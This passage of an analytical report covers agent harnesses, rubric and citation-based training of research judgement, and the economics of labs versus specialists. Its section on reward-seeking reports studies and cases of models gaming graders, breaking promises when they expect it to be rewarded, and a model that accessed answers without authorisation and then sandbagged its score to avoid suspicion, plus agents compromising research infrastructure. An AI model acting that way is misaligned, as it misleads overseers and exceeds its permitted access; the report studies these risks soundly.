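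But the ReAct harness also had different tools from the other two, with a web browser instead of a search tool and no text editor. Tools are part of a harness, so the 28 points are still a harness effect, but planning or review may not have caused it. The two planning harnesses had identical tools, and the differences between them were 26 points for Haiku, 3 for Sonnet and 1 for Opus. So among the Claude models, the effect of reorganising the work nearly disappeared as the model improved. This pattern didn't hold for Gemini, where the difference was 11 points.

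A harness can have a much larger effect when it is designed for one kind of question. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked strong models to write harnesses for weak ones. The tasks were 3,900 questions, with known answers, about what characters in a story believe or want. The strong model could practise on 5% of the questions, and the team then tested its harness on the full set. Without a harness, GPT-5.4-mini scored 48.8% and the larger GPT-5.4 scored 61.9%. With these harnesses, GPT-5.4-mini averaged 76.3% across 57 runs, and it reached 91.2% with the best one, which GPT-5.5 wrote.

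Much of the gain came from taking work away from the small model, not from drawing out latent ability that it couldn't use on its own. Many questions followed patterns that a program could handle, such as whether a character saw an object move, and harnesses that answered more questions in code tended to score higher. In one run, the system answered every question with code and fixed rules and scored 88%. That score reflects the ability of the model that wrote the code, not that of GPT-5.4-mini. Questions about conversations between several people were the hardest to reduce to rules, and code handled only about a third of them on average.

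*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) studied models small enough to run on a laptop or a home graphics card. The tasks required the agent to produce files, which a program checked. Over 288 runs with four models, Wang and Huang's harness averaged 0.886 out of 1, and three other open harnesses averaged 0.631, 0.479 and 0.405. Agents in the other harnesses often abandoned the task or never started it. The size of the lead isn't surprising, since Wang and Huang built the winning harness and the other three were designed for much larger models.

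Their most useful experiment tested the harness's check that stops a job from being marked finished when its files are missing or wrong. Turning off most of the controls at this point lowered scores by 0.152 on 18 tasks not used in the design. Adding the same requirement to the task's written instructions did not make up for the loss. So for small models at least, enforcing a rule in code works better than stating it. This may be why rewriting Codex's instructions did so little in the Faraday experiments.

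### Choosing data to train on

Of these studies, *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the closest to research. An agent had to select 10,000 examples from a pool of 665,000 to train a model that answers questions about images. The training procedure was fixed, and the score was the trained model's average on eight benchmarks. The agent could try ten selections per session and see the score each time. The model scored 28.8 without this training and 37.1 when trained on the entire pool. The best of ten random selections reached 32.5.

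On its own, Claude Code running Opus 4.7 averaged 33.7, slightly better than two published human-designed methods for this problem. But its search was narrow. In a typical session, it found a reasonable mix of sources early, then spent most of its remaining attempts adjusting the proportions. Only 27% of its attempts moved to a new type of strategy.

Kang and colleagues then tried four kinds of guidance. Two were optional: a list of possible strategies and summaries of published methods. Of the other two, one required the agent to cite evidence and state a hypothesis before every change, and the other required it to choose a published method each time, explain why it applied, and adapt it to the problem.

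| Guidance | Average score | Best session | Attempts using a new type of strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.7 | 34.0 | 27% |
| List of strategies (optional) | 33.8 | 34.0 | 43% |
| Summaries of papers (optional) | 33.6 | 33.7 | 38% |
| Evidence and hypothesis (required) | 32.9 | 33.3 | 34% |
| Adapting a published method (required) | 34.0 | 34.9 | 67% |

The harness changed what the agent tried. When the agent had to adapt published methods, it found a strategy in one session that it never found unguided. It selected examples on which the model made large errors, then removed the very worst as probable noise. This strategy scored 34.9, which beat the published methods even when they used ten times as much data.

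The effect on average scores is much less clear. The gain from 33.7 to 34.0 is smaller than the spread between sessions, and with only three unguided sessions for comparison, a best score is partly luck. The harness's designers also supplied some of the judgement by deciding that working from published methods was worth the agent's time. The agent still chose which methods to use and how to combine them.

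Under the evidence-and-hypothesis rule, the share of attempts that a model judged to rest on concrete evidence rose from 57% to 91%, but the average score fell. A harness can make an agent's reasoning look much more scientific without improving its decisions. On a project with no score, a reviewer might well have mistaken this change for progress.

### Whether stronger models benefit less

The evidence is mixed, partly because a harness can help in several ways. Some of that help only compensates for a model's weaknesses, such as producing requests the harness can't read or declaring a job finished when a required file is missing. Larger models already handle much of this themselves, and Wang and Huang argue that a harness for small models mainly has to supply what larger ones know about running a task.

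Qian and colleagues found the same pattern in a direct comparison. Harnesses from the same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 26 points, but raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's score, which started at 76.1%, by only 11. They also lowered Gemini's score in 9 of the 20 pairings of builder and benchmark, but never lowered GPT-5.4-mini's. The extra rules apparently disrupted answers that Gemini would have got right.

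The paper calls this a law, because the gain correlates strongly (0.75) with how far the unaided model was from a perfect score. But part of that correlation is automatic. If code answered every question, all models would end up with the same score, and the weakest would gain the most. A model that starts at 98%, as Gemini did on one benchmark, can't gain more than two points however good the harness is.

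This ceiling also makes it risky to extrapolate from easy tasks. Opus 4.7 had a 3-point gap on GAIA's easier questions and a 28-point gap on the harder ones, while GPT-5.5 had small gaps on both. A harness may stop mattering on last year's tasks but still matter on tasks that the newest models only sometimes complete. Consistent with this, Opus 5, which is newer than any model in these studies, gained ten points from Locus on PostTrainBench.

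### Whether the gains carry over to open-ended research

Several of the gains described here depend on the task being checkable. A builder can turn questions into code only if the questions follow rules that the builder can test against known answers, and a program can reject unfinished work only if it can detect when the work is finished. Open-ended projects contain some checkable steps, so a good harness would still save time and prevent careless failures. But the agents in the shadow evaluations already did the engineering well and still produced papers that experts rejected.

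Requiring variety seems more likely to carry over, but something still has to pick out the good ideas. The agent that had to adapt published methods used the benchmark average to decide which attempt to keep, and only 20% of its attempts improved its score, compared with 30% for the unguided agent.

The evidence that performance comes mainly from the model is also inconclusive. The weak reasoning in the traces came from models that were well behind the best by the end of 2026, and the failures persisted in harnesses that had no features meant to prevent them. The repeat of the shadow evaluations changed both the model and the harness, so it can't separate their effects.

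The right experiment would test several recent models, each in several very different harnesses, on questions that have no automatic check, and ask experts to grade the results without knowing which system produced them. Nobody appears to have done this, and cost is an obvious reason. At the shadow evaluations' budget of $3,000 per attempt, testing four models in three harnesses on ten questions would take 120 attempts and up to $360,000 in model use, and experts would then have to read 120 papers.

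### What evaluators should measure

A test can miss much of what a model does inside a good harness, as happened with Opus 4.7's ReAct scores. Evaluators call this under-elicitation. It matters most when someone uses the test result to decide whether a model is safe to release or to forecast when AI will automate research.

According to Starace, METR allows for this by treating its published figures for how long a task AI systems can complete as reasonable lower bounds. But in its original work, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning harnesses for two of the models and less on the rest. The figures may therefore understate some models' abilities more than others', so the difference between two figures could be larger or smaller than the true difference.

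On GAIA, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.7 by about 21 points in ReAct, but Opus leads by about 6 in the harness with a planner and a reviewer. A developer choosing between them could therefore favour either model after a carefully run test, depending on the harness. Starace recommends running at least one alternative harness, which would be enough to reveal a reversal like this.

Using the best available harness can instead overstate what the model contributes, as in the run where code answered every question. Trying many harnesses and reporting the highest score also rewards luck and encourages designs that fit only the test. Qian and colleagues reduced this risk by showing builders only a small sample of the questions. The best scores on that sample averaged only two points higher than the scores on the full set, so the harnesses had not merely fitted the sample.

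The right test depends on the decision. Someone assessing danger should give the model the strongest harness that a capable user could plausibly build, with a realistic budget. Someone testing whether a new model has better research judgement should keep the harness fixed, and repeat the comparison in a second harness in case the first suits one model better. A company selling a harness should show results with and without it on the newest model, because a gain measured on an older model may have disappeared.

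## The case that labs will train research ability into general models

A lab whose model does research badly can improve the harness around it or train the model further. The argument that labs will choose training, and so put research ability into the general-purpose models they sell, has four premises:

1. Labs want the ability for their own research.
2. They can train it without verifiable rewards.
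3. The same training improves other long tasks that customers pay for.
4. One training run serves every customer.

Labs almost certainly want automated researchers. It is less clear that they can train good judgement into a model, or that customers with other kinds of work would benefit from it.

### What the labs have said they want

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He described these goals as the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. OpenAI said on 6 September 2026 that it had met the intern goal, and it kept March 2028 as the target for the full researcher.

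OpenAI defines the intern as "a system", which could mean one model or many agents in an elaborate harness. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the current version as a layer of agents working around human researchers. OpenAI could therefore meet its 2028 goal without training research taste into any one model. Although the goal is good evidence that OpenAI wants research ability, it is weak evidence about whether a single model or the whole system will have it.

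OpenAI's use of agents also suggests how much it values them. By mid-August 2026, the median member of its research organisation was using more than $600 of model output a day at API prices, and the heaviest tenth of users more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to more than $150,000 and $1.75 million a year. Running the models presumably costs OpenAI less than it charges customers, but it could have sold some of that capacity. Agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, up from less than one before June.

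Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research and development is done by AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Claude led about 26% of the measured work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It was at least a collaborator in over 90% of the work, and did none of it fully autonomously. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised, so a person may still have made the most important choice. Claude itself rated the work, using about 15,000 tasks drawn from July's work records and internal messages. If it overstated its role, it probably did so in the February figure too, so the rise is more informative than the level.

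Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve already saves Google computing capacity, which gives the company a reason to want better automated research. But much of the system's direction comes from a search loop outside the model.

Labs have a particular reason to want models with good judgement now that agents do so much of the coding. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's engineers shipped eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code going into production. Human review then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take more of its researchers' time, and says computing power may also become a tighter limit. Writing code even faster does little about either problem, but a model that chooses better experiments saves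 computing, as Opus 5.5 did on TasteVal.

The labs also have reasons to hold back. OpenAI says rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, is not necessarily something it should pursue. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a coordinated slowdown. Such pauses would delay training, but also the better inner models that outside supervisory systems need.

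### Rewarding a research plan

A judge with a rubric can score a research plan, which a program cannot do. Goel, Hazra and colleagues built a training method on this idea at Meta and described it in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025). They started with 6,872 machine learning papers accepted at leading conferences. For each paper, one model described the research problem and drafted 15 requirements for a good plan, and a second model cut the list to ten.

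One problem was to design an automatic way to improve the documentation that models read before using a software tool. Some of the requirements, such as full automation, were already stated in the problem. Others, such as a rule for when to stop revising, were things a careful researcher would think of unprompted.

The model in training sees only the problem and writes a plan of up to 750 words. The grader, a frozen copy of the same model from before training, also sees the requirements. For each one, it looks for breaches of seven general guidelines, which cover faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless expense. A requirement counts as satisfied only if the grader finds no breach:

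Reward = (requirements satisfied ÷ total requirements) − 1 if the plan breaks the format rules

A plan that satisfies seven of the ten requirements scores 0.7, but if it runs to 800 words, it exceeds the length limit, loses 1 point and scores −0.3. Goel and colleagues found that plans grew much longer without the limit, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on every requirement.

A model can learn from an earlier version of itself because the earlier version grades plans against requirements taken from a finished study, and the model writing the plan doesn't have those requirements. Checking a plan against them is also easier than thinking of them. This matters to a frontier lab, which has no more capable model to learn from.

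Goel and colleagues asked 25 machine learning experts to compare a model's plans for 100 problems from before and after training, with three experts assessing each problem. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time and rated it 7.9 out of 10 on average, compared with 7.3 for the original model's plan. They also judged 84% of the requirements necessary for a good plan.

Rubric training can improve research plans, but the trained model was small and still trailed GPT-5-Thinking, a general-purpose model without this training. Nobody carried out the plans. People also supplied the research goals, because Goel and colleagues chose to leave judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. The method teaches experimental design, which general-purpose models were already doing well by late 2026 in Hall and Myers's comparison with a leading political economist.

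### When the judge is wrong

The grades were noisy. When three frontier models judged the same pairs of plans as the experts, their majority verdict agreed with the experts' at a Cohen's kappa of 0.297. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two judges would agree half the time by luck, this kappa means they agreed about 65% of the time:

0.5 + (0.5 × 0.297) = 0.65

If such a judge's errors were random, the majority of 25 verdicts would be right about 94% of the time. But the grader used in training made the same mistake repeatedly. After about 120 training steps, the scores it gave kept rising, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model not used in training, stopped keeping up. The later plans contained more unnecessary detail, which had apparently raised the weaker grader's scores.

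The experts saw a milder form of this in the step-100 version they compared. They preferred the trained model's plans for soundness but found them the more feasible of the pair only 36% of the time. Overcomplicated plans are expensive for a lab that has to pay for the experiments.

Goel and colleagues relied on a stronger model to tell when to stop training. They point out that a developer training a frontier model would need human experts for this. The cost is manageable. Their study took 225 hours of expert time, so repeating it at 20 points in a training run would take 4,500 hours, or $450,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Finding experts who agree would be harder, as Anthropic found with its TASTE benchmark.

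Training on long projects would cost much more than training on plans. Faraday's training took about 53,000 attempts at tasks lasting up to an hour. If each attempt were instead a project with $3,000 to spend on model use, the budget in the shadow evaluations, the attempts would cost $159 million at the prices customers pay. A lab could spend less by using shorter tasks, fewer attempts or cheaper models, but few specialists could afford anything close to $159 million.

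### Learning from what scientists cite

Rubrics leave out the choice of research question, which Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to train directly in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. They used citations as a record of which work other scientists had found worth building on. They formed 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one paper had many more citations than the other. A model read the two titles and abstracts, reasoned about them and picked one paper. It received a reward of 1 if it chose the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

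Training raised the accuracy of a model with 30 billion weights from 69.7% to 82.7% on new pairs of papers. An answer counted only if the model gave it with the papers in both orders. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, and chance could easily produce a gap that small on 1,000 pairs. The trained model did equally well on papers published after its training data ended. It also predicted which conference submissions reviewers would score higher, so it had learned something broader than citation counts.

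Tong and colleagues then used a smaller version of this judge to train a second model to propose follow-up studies. The model writes several ideas for the same paper, and the judge compares every pair. Each idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins, so in a group of eight, an idea that beats five of the other seven gets 5 ÷ 7 = 0.71. A panel of three frontier models preferred the trained model's ideas to those from the original model 81.5% of the time.

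In a control run whose judge had not been trained on citations, the win rate was still 73.0%. Most of the gain therefore came from optimising ideas to score well with a model judge, whether or not it had learned from citations, and other models did the final scoring. Training the judge on citations added 8.5 points, or 12.5 on more recent papers. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody tested any of the ideas by experiment.

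A more basic problem with calling this taste is that the abstract of a finished paper usually gives the results. The judge therefore already knows that the experiment worked, which someone choosing a project can't know. This may help explain why GPT-5.4 could predict citations well without special training, while the models in TASTE could barely tell strong proposals from weak ones. Papers on fashionable topics also tend to attract more citations, and the data leave out projects that researchers abandoned before publishing.

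Labs could use their internal records to link research proposals to what happened next, including the failures. Anthropic's records were detailed enough to yield 15,000 research tasks. Linked records would be a much better training signal than citations, and outsiders couldn't easily copy them. The published methods are open to anyone, since both groups trained open-weight models. These methods support the claim that research taste is partly trainable, but don't show that only labs will do the training.

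### Learning when to give up

Training can reward only what a model does, which makes a habit as rare as abandoning a failed idea hard to reinforce. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines this problem with simple games in which a familiar action, using a key, usually works, but the evidence sometimes favours another, such as using a hammer. Training mostly made models less likely to cling to the key. When habit and evidence conflicted, it moved decisions towards the better choice in all six versions tried, and on new problems it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the original model and perfect play.

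The exception was a model that hardly ever tried the hammer before training. Training kept rewarding it for using the key, and reduced its already small chance of using the hammer by a quarter to a half.

The agents in the shadow evaluations rarely started over, so this exception may apply to them. If a model abandons its approach in 10% of attempts, a group of eight attempts will include at least one restart 57% of the time. At 1%, the figure falls to 8%, and training can reward a restart only if it succeeds. A lab could address this by using a harness to force restarts during training, so that some succeed and can be rewarded. The lab would then be using the harness to train the judgement into the model's weights.

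Training may also cost a model some of the methods it already has. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) analyses training on verifiable rewards and finds that a correct but less common strategy can lose out to more widely useful ones. The mathematics resembles a standard model of competing species. In a simplified form:

Change in a strategy's share = learning rate × its share × (its success rate − the average success rate)

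Suppose a model uses method A 80% of the time, with a success rate of 90%, and method B 20% of the time, with a success rate of 60%. The average success rate is 84%. With a learning rate of 1, B's share changes by 0.2 × (0.60 − 0.84) = −0.048, falling from 20% to about 15%. If this continues, the model will eventually stop using B, even though B usually works and might be the only method that solves some unusual problem.

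A lab selling a general-purpose model would worry about losing methods that some customers rely on. Tong and colleagues report that their training preserved general abilities, but they trained small models on one narrow task, and a long research run could do more damage. The usual precaution is to mix other tasks into the training, which increases its cost.

### Buying the training tasks

A training environment combines a task, the tools for doing it and a way to score the result. Companies now build environments to sell to AI developers, and some of these environments are meant to train research skills. E.env, a start-up backed by the investor Y Combinator, makes tasks from real financial market data. According to E.env, agents in these tasks develop trading strategies, act on partial information and adapt when a strategy stops working.

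A program can compute the profit from a trading strategy, so a trading environment may teach a model to drop a failing idea without a judge grading its work against a rubric. But luck affects profit over short periods, and nobody knows yet whether a model that learns to abandon a trading strategy will also learn to abandon a hypothesis in chemistry.

The largest labs are important customers for companies that supply training material. The Information reported, based on company documents, that Mercor, which recruits experts to help train AI, relies on the biggest AI companies for its fast growth. A lab that buys from such suppliers can train its model in fields where it employs no scientists. Specialists could buy the same material, but a lab can spread the cost over many more customers.

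Labs can also make some tasks themselves. Goel and colleagues generated their rubrics automatically and released the data for free, which should lower the price of tasks that can be built from published papers. Tasks based on unpublished failures or private laboratory data would be harder to replace.

Some research problems also come with a way to measure success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known faults in AI models, including deception, and asked them to find training methods that would reduce each one. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not help. Benchmarks measured success, so a lab could turn such problems directly into training tasks. This reduces the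 need to train without verifiable rewards, at least for the parts of a lab's research that can already be measured.

### Teaching a model to please its grader

A model trained for long enough with a grader may learn to work out what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for this in OpenAI's o3, using checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from different stages of a training run without safety training. They trained two versions of each checkpoint, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

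Each version then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint almost always kept its promise when it believed the grader valued honesty. A lab that tested it only in that situation would have thought it trustworthy.

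This is especially dangerous in a research model, because its user often can't tell a sound result from one that only looks sound. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A research model could similarly invent a result and report it with a plausible error bar.

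More training may not remove a model's habit of guessing what the grader rewards. An honest model behaves the same way as one that correctly guesses that the grader rewards honesty. Both get the same reward, so training can't favour the honest one. Højmark and colleagues expect adding more kinds of training task to fail for the same reason.

More varied training could even make things worse. In the mathematical toy model of *Physics of RL*, it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. As a rough illustration, suppose a lab spreads 10,000 attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task. A habit that helps with only one kind of task can be reinforced at most 100 times, but the habit of working out what the grader rewards can be reinforced up to 10,000 times.

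If that is right, a general-purpose model runs a greater risk than a model trained on one kind of research, but the evidence is still thin because the prediction comes from a toy model. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test the prediction on real models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) describes an attempt to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints, in which the effect did not appear. The two models were trained differently, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that the effect is not inevitable.

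The risk that a model learns to please its grader probably won't stop labs from training models for research, because they already accept that risk when they train models to write code. A model that learns this is less valuable, since people have to spend time checking its work. A specialist trained with a rubric judge has the same problem.

### Whether other customers benefit

A company might pay for an agent to audit its accounts, investigate a fault in a factory or move a large program to another programming language. Like research, these jobs involve deciding what to check first, noticing when a result makes no sense and knowing when to stop. If training a model for research improves these skills in other work too, a lab can recover some of the training cost from customers who do no research.

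The best evidence for this kind of transfer comes from within research. Goel and colleagues found that training on medical papers alone improved machine learning plans by 15% and plans drawn from recent preprints in other quantitative fields by 17.5%, according to a panel of frontier models. Tong and colleagues trained one version of their judge only on computer science papers. Its accuracy in physics rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, compared with 81.2% for the version that trained on every field. The narrow training therefore delivered about two-fifths of the improvement:

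(70.9 − 64.4) ÷ (81.2 − 64.4) = 6.5 ÷ 16.8 = 39%

So some judgement carries over between sciences, but much of it does not. Neither study tested anything like an audit.

General-purpose models have recently improved at research and other long tasks at the same time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in 2024, AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the papers in one benchmark when given the original code and data, and that fifteen months later they had mastered it. Over a similar period, models became able to work on their own for many hours. But better general training could have caused both improvements. To show that research training helps customers outside research, a lab would have to train two copies of a model, one with research tasks and one with an equal amount of other work, and compare them on audits and fault-finding. No lab appears to have published such a comparison.

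OpenAI's release of GPT-Rosalind as a separate model for biology is slight evidence against labs training research ability into general models. If specialised research training improved a model's other abilities, OpenAI would have had less reason to release a separate model. But it may have done so only to control who could use it.

### One training run, many uses

A lab pays to train a model once and can then copy the weights at almost no cost. The same weights can serve its own researchers, subscribers and companies that buy access through the API, though each use still takes computing power and the lab may keep some abilities for its own staff.

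Savings on a lab's own research can justify training that outside sales alone would not. Suppose, as an invented example, that training research ability into a lab's next model would cost $200 million. The lab expects $80 million in extra profit from outside sales. It also spends $10 billion a year on research and expects the training to save 5% of that, or $500 million.

| | Outside sales only | Internal use only | Both |
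|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit | $80 million | $500 million | $580 million |
| Training cost | $200 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Net gain | −$120 million | $300 million | $380 million |

On sales alone, the lab would lose $120 million and drop the project. Internal use makes the training worthwhile even if no customer pays for it. A specialist with the same costs and sales but no large research budget would have only the sales to set against its costs, so it would lose the $120 million.

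The training could save less than 5% of the lab's research budget and still pay for itself. The lab breaks even at 2% with no outside sales, and at 1.2% with them. If people had to spend 2% of the budget checking whether the model was just pleasing its grader, the net saving would fall to 3%, or $300 million, and the training would still pay. A failed attempt costs $200 million and brings in nothing, so with a possible benefit of $580 million, the lab needs slightly better than a one-in-three chance of success to break even.

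The saving is harder to estimate. If computing accounts for $8 billion of the budget and staff for $2 billion, a model that only saves staff time has to save a quarter of it to reach $500 million. A model that chooses better experiments could save the same amount by cutting computing by about 6%. Training the model also takes computing that the lab could use for other work. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra models in August 2026, other models were using about 85% of the freed computing within a week, so a lab's spare capacity seldom stays idle.

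The calculation changes if the lab can get most of the saving from a harness. Suppose its engineers have already built one that saves 4% of the research budget with the existing model. Training that raises the saving to 5% then adds only $100 million. With $80 million in sales, the total gain is $180 million, which is $20 million less than the training costs, so the lab would do better to keep the harness. The training would be justified only if the new model saved at least 1.2% of the budget beyond what the harness already saves.

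## The case that specialists will supply it

The case for specialists is that AI labs may be slow to train research judgement into their models, even if they have good reasons to do it. Labs earn more from work that a program can check, especially coding, so they train for coding first. They also train for a mass market, where most people want a quick, agreeable answer and few want a model that spends two days looking for flaws in its own idea. Specialists have data, laboratories and expert judges that the AI labs lack, and a small supervisory system costs little to train.

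The argument depends on both the labs' neglect of research judgement and the specialists' advantages in supplying it. If specialists can't supply it either, customers go without, and if the labs supply it first, specialists have little left to sell.

### Drexler's services

The expectation that many specialised systems would automate research predates today's language models. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) expected a growing set of AI services, each doing a bounded task such as translating a document or designing a part. Many writers on AI risk at the time pictured advanced AI as a single agent that improves itself until it can do everything.

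Drexler reasoned that no single job needs every ability. A translation system, for instance, does not need to be able to train other AI systems. New jobs keep appearing, but developing a system for a new job is itself a series of tasks, which specialised systems can take over one at a time. Once specialised systems can build others, together they can do anything a general agent could, so there is little reason to build one. Drexler thought the collection would also be more reliable, because separate systems can propose rival designs and check each other's work.

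In this picture, research taste stayed mostly with people, at least at first. Drexler predicted that people would move from building systems to describing tasks and evaluating results. He also expected that defining the range of designs for an automated search to explore would depend on human insight for some time.

In *Comments on CAIS*, a critique of Drexler's "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), Ngo (2019) replied that many complex tasks don't divide cleanly into parts. To write the critique, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it along the way. It is hard to see how a service that understood the ideas could pass that impression to another that wrote essays. Choosing the next experiment seems similar, since a researcher draws on half-remembered details of earlier ones. Ngo added that people use the same mental faculties for most of what they do, so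 if many services need those faculties, a single system with all of them should be more efficient.

Something also has to combine the services, and Ngo thought that an overseer trained to do this would need a broad understanding of the world. Such an overseer is close to a trained supervisor, so the objection applies directly to a product like Faraday. A supervisor that needs broader knowledge is also harder to keep small.

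In a summary of Drexler's report, Shah (2019) accepted that specialised services would come first, because systems assembled from parts tend to be available sooner and need less computing. But in computer vision and language, single networks trained on the whole task had eventually outperformed assemblies of parts, and Shah expected general agents to overtake services in the same way.

General-purpose language models also changed the costs. Suppose 100 services each need their own model. At $50 million apiece, the models would cost $5 billion. If a developer can instead train one general model for $1 billion and adapt it 100 times for $1 million each, the total falls to $1.1 billion. A few large companies then train the general models, and many smaller ones can afford to adapt them. Most of today's specialists, including Faraday's makers, do the adapting.

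Drexler's argument was mainly about the form advanced AI would take, and he thought automated research was compatible with either strong or weak centralisation. Even if many specialised services end up running research, a single lab could own all of them.

### What the labs train first

A lab will neglect a profitable project only when it lacks the resources to do all of them. Suppose it has enough computing this quarter for one of two training projects, each costing $100 million. Better coding would bring in $300 million and better research judgement $150 million, so the lab puts off research even though it would make money. Once the easy gains in coding are gone and another round would bring in only $120 million, the lab would choose research. This kind of neglect therefore gives specialists an opening only while more profitable work remains. The opening may never appear if the lab also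 counts what better research judgement would save on its own research.

A second cause of neglect, which could last longer, is that developers improve what they can measure. If nobody can score a model's choice of research question, developers can't easily tell whether a change to the training made it better or worse. A lab could sincerely want better taste and still spend most of its effort on abilities it can measure.

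The evidence for neglect differs between parts of research. Models have improved quickly at experimental design, which doesn't fit the claim that it has been neglected. The claim fits better for choosing research questions, which most models did badly in the tests by Hall and Myers and by Baig and colleagues.

Poor results don't prove that the labs neglected this ability, though. They may have tried to train it and failed, in which case specialists would probably struggle too. One way to test this is to give a small model cheap, targeted training and see whether it outperforms the frontier models.

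### A small judge of research ideas

In *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tried this using the record of which journals published which papers. They sorted journals in eight fields into four tiers of prestige, then reduced each paper to a short pitch that gave its research question and theoretical framing but not its methods, results, authors or journal. The judge had to name the journal's tier from the pitch.

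Gong and colleagues ran their most detailed test in management research. They fine-tuned (further trained) several models on 4,479 pitches labelled with the right tier. The models learned to give the label without reasoning first. The test used 120 pitches from papers published after June 2025, 30 from each tier. Gong and colleagues gave the same pitches to 11 frontier models in March 2026 and to 48 journal editors and editorial board members. In a separate test, some of the models chose the better of two pitches.

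| Judge | Names the right tier | Picks the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25% | 50% |
| Average of 11 frontier models | 31.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of the 11 at naming tiers | 38.8% | 77.3% |
| Majority vote of the experts | 41.6% | – |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 55.0% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 59.2% | – |

An open-weight model with only 4 billion parameters judged tiers best. GPT-5.5, a newer model tested in May, named the right tier only 27.1% of the time in management, and reasoning at length didn't improve its overall accuracy across the eight fields. Gong and colleagues conclude that general progress in AI can't replace training on what each field selects.

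The fine-tuned GPT-4.1's lead over Gemini was much smaller on pairs than on tiers. On tiers, Gemini beat chance by 13.8 points, 46% of the fine-tuned model's 30-point margin. On pairs, it beat chance by 27.3 points, 80% of the fine-tuned model's 34.3. GPT-5.2 scored slightly higher than Gemini on pairs, at 78.7%, and GPT-4.1 scored 76.0% before any of this training.

A judge can know which ideas are better and still be bad at assigning them to tiers. A judge that rated every pitch one tier too high, except those already at the top, would get only the top quarter right. It would score 25%, the same as guessing, yet it would put almost every pair from different tiers in the right order. Much of what the fine-tuned models learned was probably where the boundaries between tiers lie. A system choosing between two experiments may not need to know those boundaries, though an editor does.

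It is also unclear whether the tiers test a model's judgement of ideas, because a fine-tuned model might learn which subjects each journal tends to publish and guess the journal from the subject. Gong and colleagues answer that models without the training score close to chance, so surface cues can't be enough. This doesn't settle the matter, because training is how a model would learn to connect subjects with tiers. Testing the model on journals it had never seen would give better evidence.

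Still, this tests taste better than predicting citations from abstracts, as Tong and colleagues did, because the judge can't see whether the study worked. It shares one of that test's gaps, since every pitch comes from a paper that was eventually published. A model that learns from editors may also learn their prejudices, including a documented one against unusual work.

### Cheap for everyone

Training three models in each of the eight fields cost about $80 in OpenAI fees and took 72 hours on an A100, a chip that was already several years old. At an assumed $2 an hour for the chip, the total is about $224. The winning model needed about one hour.

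The low price strongly supports the claim that a specialist can afford to train a judge. But a lab, a drug company or a doctoral student can also afford it, so the market is open to them as well. OpenAI itself sold part of the training, because two of the fine-tuned models were its own.

The small judges also generalised poorly. When Gong and colleagues shortened the management pitches to brief statements of the idea, the small GPT-4.1-nano fell from 57.5% to 33.3%, while the full GPT-4.1 fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. In the seven fields left out of training, the full model averaged 37.9% and the 4-billion-weight winner 32.4%. Standards also change over time, and a model trained on papers from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on recent ones, against 58.3% for the same model trained on newer papers. A specialist could cope by training a new judge for each field every year or two. But if larger models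 generalise further beyond their training, whoever owns the largest models has an advantage.

### Agreeable models

Chatbot companies train their models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Gong and colleagues think this explains why the frontier models judged so leniently. Six of the 11 put no management pitches in the lowest tier, and Claude Opus 4.6 put 87% of the pitches in one tier. The AI reviewer in the shadow evaluations was also too lenient.

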